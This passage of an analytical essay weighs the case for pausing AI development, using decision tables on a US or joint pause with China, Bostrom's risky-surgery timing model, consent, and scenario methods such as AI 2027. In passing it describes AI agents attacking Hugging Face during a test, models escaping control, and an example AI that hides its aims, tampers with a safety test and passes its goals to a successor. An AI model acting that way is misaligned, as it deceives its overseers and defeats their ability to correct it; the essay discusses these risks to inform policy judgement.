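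By the same arithmetic, somebody can consistently support a slowdown and oppose a pause by America alone. If America halves its pace and China continues at full speed, a six-month lead lasts a year. Suppose such a slowdown gives a 16% chance of takeover, a 12% chance of Chinese dominance and a 72% chance of a good outcome. With r at 0, the slowdown is worth 72, more than continuing (70) or pausing alone (60). With r at 80, it is worth 81.6, more than continuing (78) but less than pausing alone (84).

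A country can lead in computing power as well as in models. Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which it considers the most important ingredient of advanced AI, and it credits export controls with defending that lead. American companies would presumably keep their chips during a pause. China could then catch up by repeating what the Americans had already done, but still find it hard to go much further. The Americans could restart with more computing power than their rivals. The lead that Anthropic wants to protect is therefore also a reason to think that a short pause would do less lasting damage.

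#### Whether China could control it

American companies can't yet reliably control their own agents, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and there is little reason to expect Chinese companies to do better. Bessent mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He thinks the incident helped the Chinese realise how powerful the technology is.

If China might lose control of its AI, Chinese dominance becomes less likely but AI takeover becomes more likely, so this possibility is not a clear point in favour of a pause. With 70% for each of the first two steps, there is a 49% chance that China overtakes during a pause. If it then has a 30% chance of losing control, and losing control means takeover, the probability of takeover by this route is about 15%, which is more than the 10% in the original table for takeover after a lone pause. If China's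 chance of losing control is 70% instead, the probability of Chinese dominance falls from 24% to about 10%, while that of takeover by this route rises to 34%.

Doubts that China could control advanced AI make a pause by the United States alone look worse to anyone who prefers Chinese rule to AI takeover. Doubts that the United States could control it make such a pause look better, because they make continuing look riskier. Someone who thinks that nobody will be able to control these systems for many years should want both countries to stop.

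#### Whether a lead would last

The leap from having the best AI to dominating the world gets the least attention. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

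The question is a good one, but it doesn't refute the argument. There could be a range of abilities at which AI is decisive in war but still obeys its owners. The argument requires that range to be wide enough for China to spend some time in it, and a race is likely to shorten that time. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly criticises American policy for coming to centre on the "unspecified advantages" that China might gain from reaching AGI first. A step this vague is as much of a problem as an overly detailed one, because nobody can look for evidence for or against it.

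Bauschard also asks how China would respond if America were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. The original table leaves out one possible response, war. If continuing adds a 5% chance of a war as bad as takeover, and the chance of good outcomes falls by the same amount, continuing is worth 65 + 0.1r. The break-even value of r then falls from 50 to 25, so many more people should prefer a pause.

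The table also favors continuing by counting American success as a good outcome. In one ending of *AI 2027*, America wins and a small committee controls the superintelligence. Someone who would value that future at 60 would need to move it from the good outcomes to its own column. Knowing that a government is authoritarian is also not enough to set r. A government that represses its own people might or might not try to rule everyone else, and a person who cares equally about people in every country has to include Chinese citizens, who would live under that government in either case.

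### If China pauses too

All of this assumes that America pauses alone. A joint pause needs its own row, because China wouldn't be catching up during it. Suppose a joint pause gives a 10% chance of takeover, a 10% chance of Chinese dominance and an 80% chance of a good outcome. Its value is then 80 + 0.1r, which is 10 points higher than the value of continuing, whatever r is. On these numbers, even someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as takeover should want a joint pause.

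China might agree to a joint pause and cheat. If the cheating goes undetected, America is in effect pausing alone, and the outcome is worth 60 + 0.3r. With r at 0, the joint pause is still better than continuing as long as the chance of undetected cheating is below 50%. A higher r raises that threshold. Better ways to check what is running in foreign data centres would therefore help answer the China argument. Amodei stresses that compliance is difficult to verify.

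His advice to try for a global pause despite "very low" chances also makes sense in these terms. If America carries on while it asks, and pauses only if China agrees, asking adds 10 points multiplied by the probability of agreement. At 5%, that is a gain of only half a point, but asking has almost no downside.

#### Pausing before the talks

Some supporters of a pause want America to stop before China has agreed to anything. Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, sets out such a plan in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland 2026), written for the AI Futures Project. America would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume, as slowly as it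 could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

Lifland agrees with Amodei about the danger of losing to China, but they disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that this would take many years of slowdown. Others argue against a pause because America's lead over China is short. Lifland thinks that because the lead is far shorter than the slowdown required, an international agreement to pause is probably necessary.

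His plan is better than the lone pause in the original table because America would start again if China refused to cooperate, though by then America would have lost some of its lead. Suppose that after failed talks there is a 19% chance of takeover, a 14% chance of Chinese dominance and a 67% chance of a good outcome.

Ben, whose r is 20, opposes a lone pause. For him, continuing is worth 72, a joint pause 82, and resuming after failed talks 69.8. If America continues while proposing a joint pause and has a 5% chance of agreement, the expected value is 72.5. Pausing first does better only if it raises the chance of agreement above about 22%. His choice should therefore depend on whether pausing first would make China more than four times as likely to agree.

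There is little evidence on whether a pause would make an agreement with China easier to reach, and it is mixed. Lifland expects a pause to signal seriousness, and Beijing might understandably distrust a proposal from a country that is still racing. But Bessent said in May that he didn't think there would be any talks with China on AI if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, giving up part of the lead could make an agreement harder to reach.

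Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September essay is fairly good evidence that China would reject the package he proposed, but weaker evidence about a pause that binds both sides equally. Chinese officials dismissed the essay as a Cold War script, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Besides proposing a slowdown, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. Almost any government would object to a plan under which it slows down and its rival keeps the best chips.

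#### The alert channel

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). However, in an interview published in early October, Bessent still spoke of the system as something he planned to propose. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

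In November, Bessent announced a wider dialogue on superintelligence, in which the two countries would share how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes clear that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down.

The channel hardly changes the value of a lone pause, but it should slightly raise the probability of a joint one. Suppose China had a 90% chance of agreeing to an alert channel if it were open to a joint pause, and a 60% chance if it were not. Someone who previously gave a joint pause a 5% chance should now give it about 7%. The evidence is weak because governments often want a hotline when they intend to keep competing. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963 and continued their arms race for decades.

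The channel could matter more after an accident. If a Chinese model broke out of a company's systems and Beijing reported it promptly, American officials would learn something about how well China controls its AI and whether it keeps its agreements. Both affect the value of a joint pause, and officials now have little evidence on either.

### Race messages and public opinion

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They tested three messages about an AI arms race with China against a control group. One urged America to invest heavily to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

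Participants then said how far they agreed that America should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. The messages mostly had little effect, except that the warning with the Musk quotation lowered support for military investment. Telling people that America had to stay ahead had no clear effect, perhaps because many of them already thought so.

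The answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated, so people who wanted more investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation. Wanting both is consistent, and close to Amodei's view, since he wants export controls and talks. But the experiment is old, and it asked about military spending. We can't infer from it how the same messages would affect support for a pause today, or whether they would change people's credences or their stakes.

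A survey about a pause also has to specify who would be pausing. Ben would oppose a pause by America alone but support a joint one with China. If a pollster asks only whether "the United States should pause AI development", his answer depends on which of these he imagines. He would say no if the question added "even if China continues" and yes if it added "if China does the same", though his views of China and AI would not have changed.

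## Russian roulette or risky surgery

Some opponents of a pause call AI development a race, and some supporters call it Russian roulette. In the game, a player loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his head and pulls the trigger. He has a one-in-six chance of dying, can't improve his odds, gains little if he survives, and could have chosen not to play. Players usually volunteer, but people who apply the comparison to AI mean that companies are risking everyone else's lives without their consent.

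At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accused governments of neglecting their duty by letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bove (2026) reported the remark in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Russell gave no probability. His complaint was mainly about consent and oversight, since companies are taking a risk that everybody bears. He also believed that each chief executive would like to stop, but that competitors would overtake any who stopped alone and investors would remove them. That is a good reason for governments to step in, but it also means that stopping is harder for each company than the comparison to Russian roulette suggests.

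Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, put the danger much higher in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They think even relatively safe AI would amount to playing the game "with a live round in almost every chamber". If that means five rounds in six chambers, the chance of death is 83%.

The article argues that controlling a superintelligence would require people to explain and predict its choices, and to check those explanations and predictions. It concludes that the problem has no solution, because nobody could do this for a system far smarter than they are. That conclusion is premature, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. An amateur chess player with a grandmaster on his team, for example, can expect to do well without predicting the grandmaster's moves.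 People would need good evidence about what the AI wants, which is hard to get, but the article doesn't show that getting it is impossible.

Hunt and Yampolskiy want a pause, and write that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence". The most serious criticism of the roulette comparison has been of this claim.

### A patient with a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that people have no safe alternative to developing superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will be dead within decades. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill him anyway, and success would give him many healthy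 years.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people have 40 years left on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country today. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years or so on average (1 / 0.0007). If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

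(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x can be as high as about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success brings L years instead, x has to be below 1 − 40/L.

| Average years of life after success | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|
| 48 | 17% (one round in six chambers) |
| 60 | 33% |
| 240 | 83% (five rounds in six chambers) |
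| 1,400 | 97% |

At Russian roulette's one-in-six risk of death, the gamble breaks even on life expectancy if success gives people 48 years, eight more than they would have had anyway. Someone who rejects the gamble because one in six is obviously too high must therefore either expect very little from success or care about something besides life expectancy.

Most people care about more than life expectancy. Bostrom points out that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately, even though the toss leaves their life expectancy unchanged. As a simple illustration, suppose the value of a life grows with the square root of its length. The limit then falls from 97% to 83% if success brings 1,400 years, and from 33% to 18% if it brings 60. If people instead value each year about 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses in later models, the limit for the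 1,400-year case falls to 44%. Making life after success twice as good raises it to 72%. All of these limits are still above one in six.

In this model, x is the probability that everyone dies, not the probability of AI takeover. Bostrom adds that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the limit for x. But survivors of a takeover might not get 1,400 good years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the related problem that AI might help a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Medicine that extends good lives could also extend lives spent in servitude. The model doesn't include any outcome worse than death.

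### How long to wait

A patient can sometimes put off an operation until a better surgeon is available. Bostrom's timing model gives humanity the same option. Safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at a rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years. Let m₀ be the death rate before a launch, m₁ the death rate after a successful one, p₀ the risk of launching today, and r the rate at which that risk falls. A launch after t years gives an expected remaining life of:

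E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Suppose a launch today has roulette's one-in-six chance of killing everyone, and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. After a year the risk is 15%, but 2.5% of people have died in the meantime. A person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch has dropped from 83.3% to 82.9%, so launching at once would have been better. If research instead halves the risk each year, waiting a year raises the chance of survival to 89.4%. The best wait is then about 2.3 years, by which time the risk has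 fallen to 3.4%.

Progress that is very fast or very slow favours an early launch, because fast research soon finishes the job and slow research makes waiting pointless. In most of Bostrom's examples, the best wait is less than ten years. (One entry in his table of waiting times is wrong. With a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, his formula gives about 31 years, where the table has 14.3.)

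The surgery comparison can also support a pause. In the decision table for a country pausing alone, the pause cut the risk of takeover from 20% to 10%. If we ignore the rival country and assume takeover would kill everyone, Bostrom's timing model favours that pause as long as it lasts less than about five years.

The model also seems to overstate the harm of short waits. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. In the model, 2.5% die each year, because Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time instead of letting the risk rise with age. His formula gives a best wait of eight months when the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the death rate instead starts at 0.75% and rises slowly as today's population ages, the best wait is roughly ten years. Bostrom's heart patient expects to live only a few more months,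 but the average person has decades left and so has more time to wait for a good surgeon.

#### Fast, then slow

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before AGI exists from the time between its arrival and its launch. He expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI arrives, because researchers can then study and test the real system. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, then by 25% a year for one year, and then much more slowly. The risk falls by almost half over those first 1.3 years.

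He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI already exists and the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause in his main scenario lasts 1.3 years, exactly until the fast progress ends. If AGI would normally take another five years but people could speed it up as much as they liked, the best plan at a 20% risk would be to build it immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

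This advice follows almost directly from the rates he chose. If research on today's models were just as productive, there would be much less reason to hurry towards AGI. The plan also assumes that AI is safe until someone launches it, yet OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A much more capable system could escape during the pause meant for studying it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the choice between an early and a late pause in more general terms. Safety research done during a late pause can be more productive because the models are stronger, and its findings have less time to go out of date. In some of the paper's cases, half of all safety knowledge becomes useless with each unit of progress in capability. But a late pause leaves people unprotected against the dangers that come before it. The better timing depends on the size of these effects,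 which nobody has measured well.

Bostrom also lists fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. An exemption for national security could shift AI work to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary pause might become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he admits that current leads are only a few months.

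These are reasonable worries, but he gives none of them a probability, and he mentions only a couple of ways that a campaign for a pause could do unexpected good. He unpacks only one side, so a reader should also list the ways that hurrying could go wrong.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculations cover only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In earlier work, he showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, because extinction would prevent so many future lives. Hunt and Yampolskiy also count future lives, and stress that humanity could have billions of years ahead of it.

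The difference can decide the matter. Suppose that a woman with 40 years left values humanity's continued existence as much as V extra years of her own life, and thinks that humanity would survive without superintelligence. For her, launching is better than never launching only if:

(1 − x) × (L + V) > 40 + V

If success would bring her 60 years and V is also 60, the highest acceptable risk falls from 33% to 17%, the same as the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette. If success would bring 1,400 years, V has to be 6,760 to lower the limit to that level. Bostrom can add that an aligned superintelligence might protect future generations from other dangers, which would raise the limit again.

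Even a modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the wait in the timing model. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations by waiting longer to launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to almost eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%.

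Another commenter thought the person-affecting view was too far from how people think to be a good basis for advice to society. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. That is true, but politicians who spend little on future generations could still regard human extinction as a disaster. Bostrom does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and says he is studying one part of ethics at a time.

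#### A gamble with everyone's life, or a certain death toll

Counting only average years of life has another odd result. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, and Bostrom accepts in a footnote that x could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. If 97% of people died and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, the average would be 42 years, two more than without superintelligence. Almost everyone would consider it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

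One critic of the footnote argued that the gamble is even worse than the certain death of 97% of people, because the surviving 3% could rebuild and have descendants, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be highly misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are equally good or bad, and that the lottery would make people's lives extremely unequal.

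This is a fair defence of Bostrom, who never recommended a 97% risk, but as the critic pointed out, the difficulty remains in his timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, life expectancy is highest if the launch goes ahead while there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die. People who would refuse to sacrifice a third of humanity for longer lives need a reason other than average years of life to accept that gamble.

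### Who gets to decide

Surgeons ask for consent before they operate. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom has "not a word about consent". Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks it reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström also doubts that most people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that the average person would dismiss outright an offer of a 1,000-year life in return for even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. Proponents could say that such people misunderstand their own interests, but he considers acting on that belief unacceptably paternalistic when the risk is so high.

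Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that the patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, and that studying the trade-offs can help whoever has to decide. Writing about the risks of an operation is indeed different from performing it, but humanity isn't a single patient. If success would add 20 years to everyone's life, someone with 10 years left gains on average if the risk of death is below 67%, while someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 25%. At a risk of 40%, the first should want the operation and the second should refuse it, yet a single launch would decide for both. Bostrom agrees that people's interests diverge, and says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. He also thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would be a reason to hurry.

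In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it was safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. This suggests that companies don't have the American public's consent, let alone the world's. We can't infer from this polling how people would choose if the question specified a level of risk and a gain in years of life.

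A pause also affects people without their consent, including patients who would die before a cure arrived. But most people think that exposing someone to a risk of death requires much clearer permission than delaying a treatment that nobody has invented yet.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying would make sense if only existing people mattered. The accusation is partly fair. Bostrom put "Existing People" in his subtitle, explains the restriction near the start, and says that his analysis supports no particular policy. But his abstract begins by saying that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and unlike Russian roulette, and his conclusion repeats the comparison, both times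 without this restriction. In one version of the paper he wrote that it is "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, and in another that it is "plausible". Readers will probably remember the surgery comparison longer than the assumptions behind it.

### Whether people can change the odds

In his November essay, Amodei recalls that people used to talk about building AI as if it meant rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He considers this fundamentally wrong because the danger depends on how people build and govern AI, including how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what is happening inside the model, and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong.

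He is surely right that people can affect the risk, but they still need a probability. Suppose disaster has a 5% chance if companies are careful and a 40% chance if they are careless, and the two cases are equally likely. The overall risk is then 22.5%. Amodei can use the two figures, since he helps to decide how careful one company will be. A nurse in Manila has almost no influence over any AI company, so for her the 22.5% is much like the odds in a game of chance. Evidence that careful companies could make AI safe wouldn't reassure her unless she had reason to expect companies to be careful.

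A temporary pause is easier to justify when people can reduce the risk. If safety research made no difference in Bostrom's timing model, waiting would let people die without making the launch any safer, so the best choice would be to launch immediately if the risk was below 97% and never to launch if it was higher. Hunt and Yampolskiy ask for a pause while humanity considers what it is doing. But if they are right that nobody can ever solve the control problem, that pause should end in a permanent ban, because more safety research wouldn't help.

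Amodei concludes instead that companies should slow down without stopping. People can change the odds, but whether a slowdown or a pause would change them more depends on how much safety research each would allow before AI became dangerous, and on what competitors such as China did in the meantime.

### What each comparison takes for granted

People can accept parts of these comparisons without accepting the whole. Someone could agree with Bostrom that life without superintelligence is far from safe, and with Russell that private companies have no right to gamble with everyone's lives. That person might support an early launch, but only after a vote. The table separates the assumptions so that readers can judge each on its own evidence.

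| | Russian roulette | Risky surgery | Cosmic dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | Fixed by the number of rounds in the gun | Possibly high, but lower if the patient waits for a better surgeon | Fixed, whatever people do |
| Baseline | The player puts the gun down and nobody is hurt | The patient's disease eventually kills him | Left open |
| Benefit of success | Little or none | Many more years of healthy life | Left open |
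| Consent | Players volunteer in the real game, but companies play with the lives of people who never agreed | A real patient decides for himself, but nobody has asked humanity | Left open |

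## How to use scenarios without overrating them

A scenario can be useful even to a reader who doesn't use it to estimate a probability. The writer has to say what happens next, and this exposes vague claims and missing steps that are easy to overlook in an abstract argument.

### Writing the future one year at a time

In his early scenario *What 2026 looks like* (2021), Kokotajlo foresaw American controls on chip exports. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He thought most stories instead start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. He had to invent many details, and he expected the real world to diverge quickly from his account.

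Kokotajlo's scenario "What 2026 Looks Like" diverged from events less than he expected. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) picked out 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024 and rated 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. The share rated fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024. The ratings are rough, since they took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and had probably been wrong about a flood of AI propaganda.

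Writing the story also led him to a question he would otherwise have missed, since an ordinary list of forecasts covers only the questions somebody has already thought of. Once his story had hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots, he had to decide how the chatbots would answer questions about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would start with flat denials and that customers would push them towards something more interesting. He now considers that guess partly right.

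The published story stops at 2026, but in Kokotajlo's unfinished draft of 2027, AI takes over. He later wrote that many readers who expected advanced AI to be more than 20 years away found the story about right, without noticing where it was heading. Someone who accepts every year of the story but gives takeover soon afterwards almost no chance should be able to name the step she rejects, though she may have a good reason to reject it.

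When Collier asked how much this record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". That seems right. *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than the 2021 story but covers more technological change. There may also be a selection effect, since he wrote the 2021 story for a workshop where participants were to write future histories and criticise each other's (Kokotajlo 2021, *Vignettes workshop*). If enough people write such histories, one may do well partly by luck, and people will remember that one.

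### Testing a plan by telling it as a story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. For example, if the policy is "beat China to AGI" and America gets there a year ahead, America could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or enjoy rapid growth until China catches up. Anyone writing the scenario has to choose among these, but the slogan leaves open which of them counts as winning.

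It is hard to see how a law that makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause would determine whether OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Liability might still be a good policy against other dangers, as the AI Futures Project accepts, but supporters of liability should then describe a future in which those dangers are the main ones.

The best evidence for the method is that it changed the team's own plan. The team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best programmers, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist. So it added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its current policy priorities to match.

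Failing the test is much stronger evidence against a policy than passing it is evidence in favor. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. A client can reasonably refuse to consider a firm without a blueprint, but shouldn't hire every firm that has one. A determined writer can find some future in which almost any policy works, so the team suggests asking how far the writer had to depart from the most likely future to make the policy work. The team also warns that people who have written a scenario in painstaking detail may overrate its likelihood.

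The team also tests a story by asking whether everyone in it is doing what best serves their interests. This helps catch treaties that the signatories would obviously want to break. But as one reader objected, some leaders act on ego or whim, so a story in which every government calculates carefully can be unrealistic.

### When the vivid story is a success

The AI Futures Project published its own plan, Plan A, as a long scenario in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, inspect each other's data centres and make AI research public. In the mid-2030s they pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

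A reader who spends an hour on a story where the treaty holds could easily become overconfident in the plan, the same mistake Carroll's students made about the election. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. These estimates imply only a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

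That is no reason to reject Plan A, since an unlikely plan can still be the best one available. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably wouldn't listen. The 15% risk matters more for choosing between plans, but it has to be compared with the risk under the alternatives, and the storytelling could mislead readers about that comparison.

Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests. The team also wrote short scenarios for three plans in which America races or slows down only a little. In those, talks with China fail because America won't let China verify American compliance. The recommended plan therefore has a wiser American government than the other three plans do. A fair comparison would give every plan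 the same government.

The team's tabletop exercises help a bit, because other people play the governments and companies. About 10 of roughly 100 games began with the two countries already wanting a deal like Plan A. These games went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In one, the countries restricted computing power without making research transparent, and alignment research made little progress. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, alignment succeeded but the American president became a dictator. Ten games are weak evidence, especially because the team wrote the plan, ran the games, and assumed the hardest political step at the start.

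### Several futures side by side

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five futures instead of one. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so officials can test how a policy would perform in each.

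The Government Office for Science doesn't assign probabilities to the scenarios and says that estimating their likelihood is outside its scope. It would be a mistake to give each one 20%. For the original set in 2023, officials combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways and removed the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative. The new set uses much the same method. Misaligned AI is the central danger in one of the five scenarios, but this reflects a choice of contrasting stories and isn't an estimate of its probability. The scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

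The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. A department can do without them if it wants a policy that works in all five futures. But a pause might be very valuable in Take-Off and a serious mistake in Slow Burn, so a minister choosing whether to support one has to decide how much weight to give each future. Without explicit probabilities, she may give the most weight to whichever future she finds easiest to picture.

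### A procedure for readers

The following steps combine the strengths of a single detailed story with those of a set of stories. Evidence supports some of the steps individually, and the others rest only on logic.

1. **Record a credence before reading.** Define takeover, choose a date, and use the same wording afterwards. The public's answers about extinction from AI differed enormously between two versions of the question, so a change of wording could swamp the effect of the story.
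2. **Divide all futures into groups that can't overlap, and make them add up to 100%.** The physicians in Tel Aviv overrated every outcome when each group judged only one.
3. **Write rival stories in equal detail.** This follows from the experiments on unpacking. But Tetlock's work with political experts suggests that more stories can inflate every estimate unless the total stays fixed.
4. **Mark the essential steps.** Reverse each detail and ask whether the ending still follows, as with the theft in *AI 2027*. The support for this step is logical.
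5. **Estimate the whole directly and by steps.** A gripping story can inflate the direct estimate, and the multiple-stage fallacy can deflate the other. If they differ, look for the reason instead of taking the average.
6. **Record values separately from probabilities, also before reading.** In the experiments on affect, people who read only about a technology's risks changed their ratings of its benefits.

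### From 10% to 25%

Maya gives AI takeover by 2050 a 10% chance. She then reads a story in which a company's AI hides its aims, helps train a successor that shares them, and eventually takes control of the country. Her estimate rises to 25%. Fortunately, she had written down a full set of probabilities before reading the story.

| What happens by 2050 | Before the story | Just after it | After checking |
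|---|---|---|---|
| AI never becomes capable enough to take over | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| AI becomes capable enough, but people keep control | 50% | 50% | 45% |
| A company loses control of its AI, which takes over | 6% | 18% | 11% |
| AI takes over by any other route | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | 115% | 100% |

Her new probabilities add up to 115%, because she has raised her probability of takeover without lowering any other. She has also raised the figure for other routes from 4% to 7%, although the story contained no information about them, so she puts it back to 4%.

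Next, she writes a story of the same length in which people keep control. Engineers notice that the AI has tampered with a safety test, a competitor confirms it, and the company goes back to an older model. Each step is plausible, so she lowers her direct estimate for the company route from 18% to 15%.

She then crosses out the names, the dates and a subplot about a stolen model, which leaves four essential steps: AI becomes capable enough (60%), the company's system is misaligned (40%), the company fails to correct this in time (50%), and the AI takes lasting control (50%). Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Their product is 6%, which matches her original figure for this route.

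One argument in the story was new to Maya. If a company uses its current AI to train and test the next one, a misaligned AI could pass on its aims and help to hide them. Maya can investigate how much companies rely on AI for this work. Suppose she finds that they rely on it heavily and raises her probability for the third step from 50% to 75%. The product of the probabilities is now 9%, still well below her direct estimate of 15%.

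She looks for the reason and realises that an AI that has already fooled its developers is probably also good at resisting attempts to stop it. She raises the last step from 50% to 60%, which brings the product to about 11%. She can't find a reason for the other four percentage points, so she drops them. Her total probability of takeover is now 15%.

The correction to the last step had nothing to do with the story. If she had made it beforehand, her original total would have been about 11%. Learning about the training of successors therefore justifies a rise of about 4 points, but the story had raised her estimate by 15.

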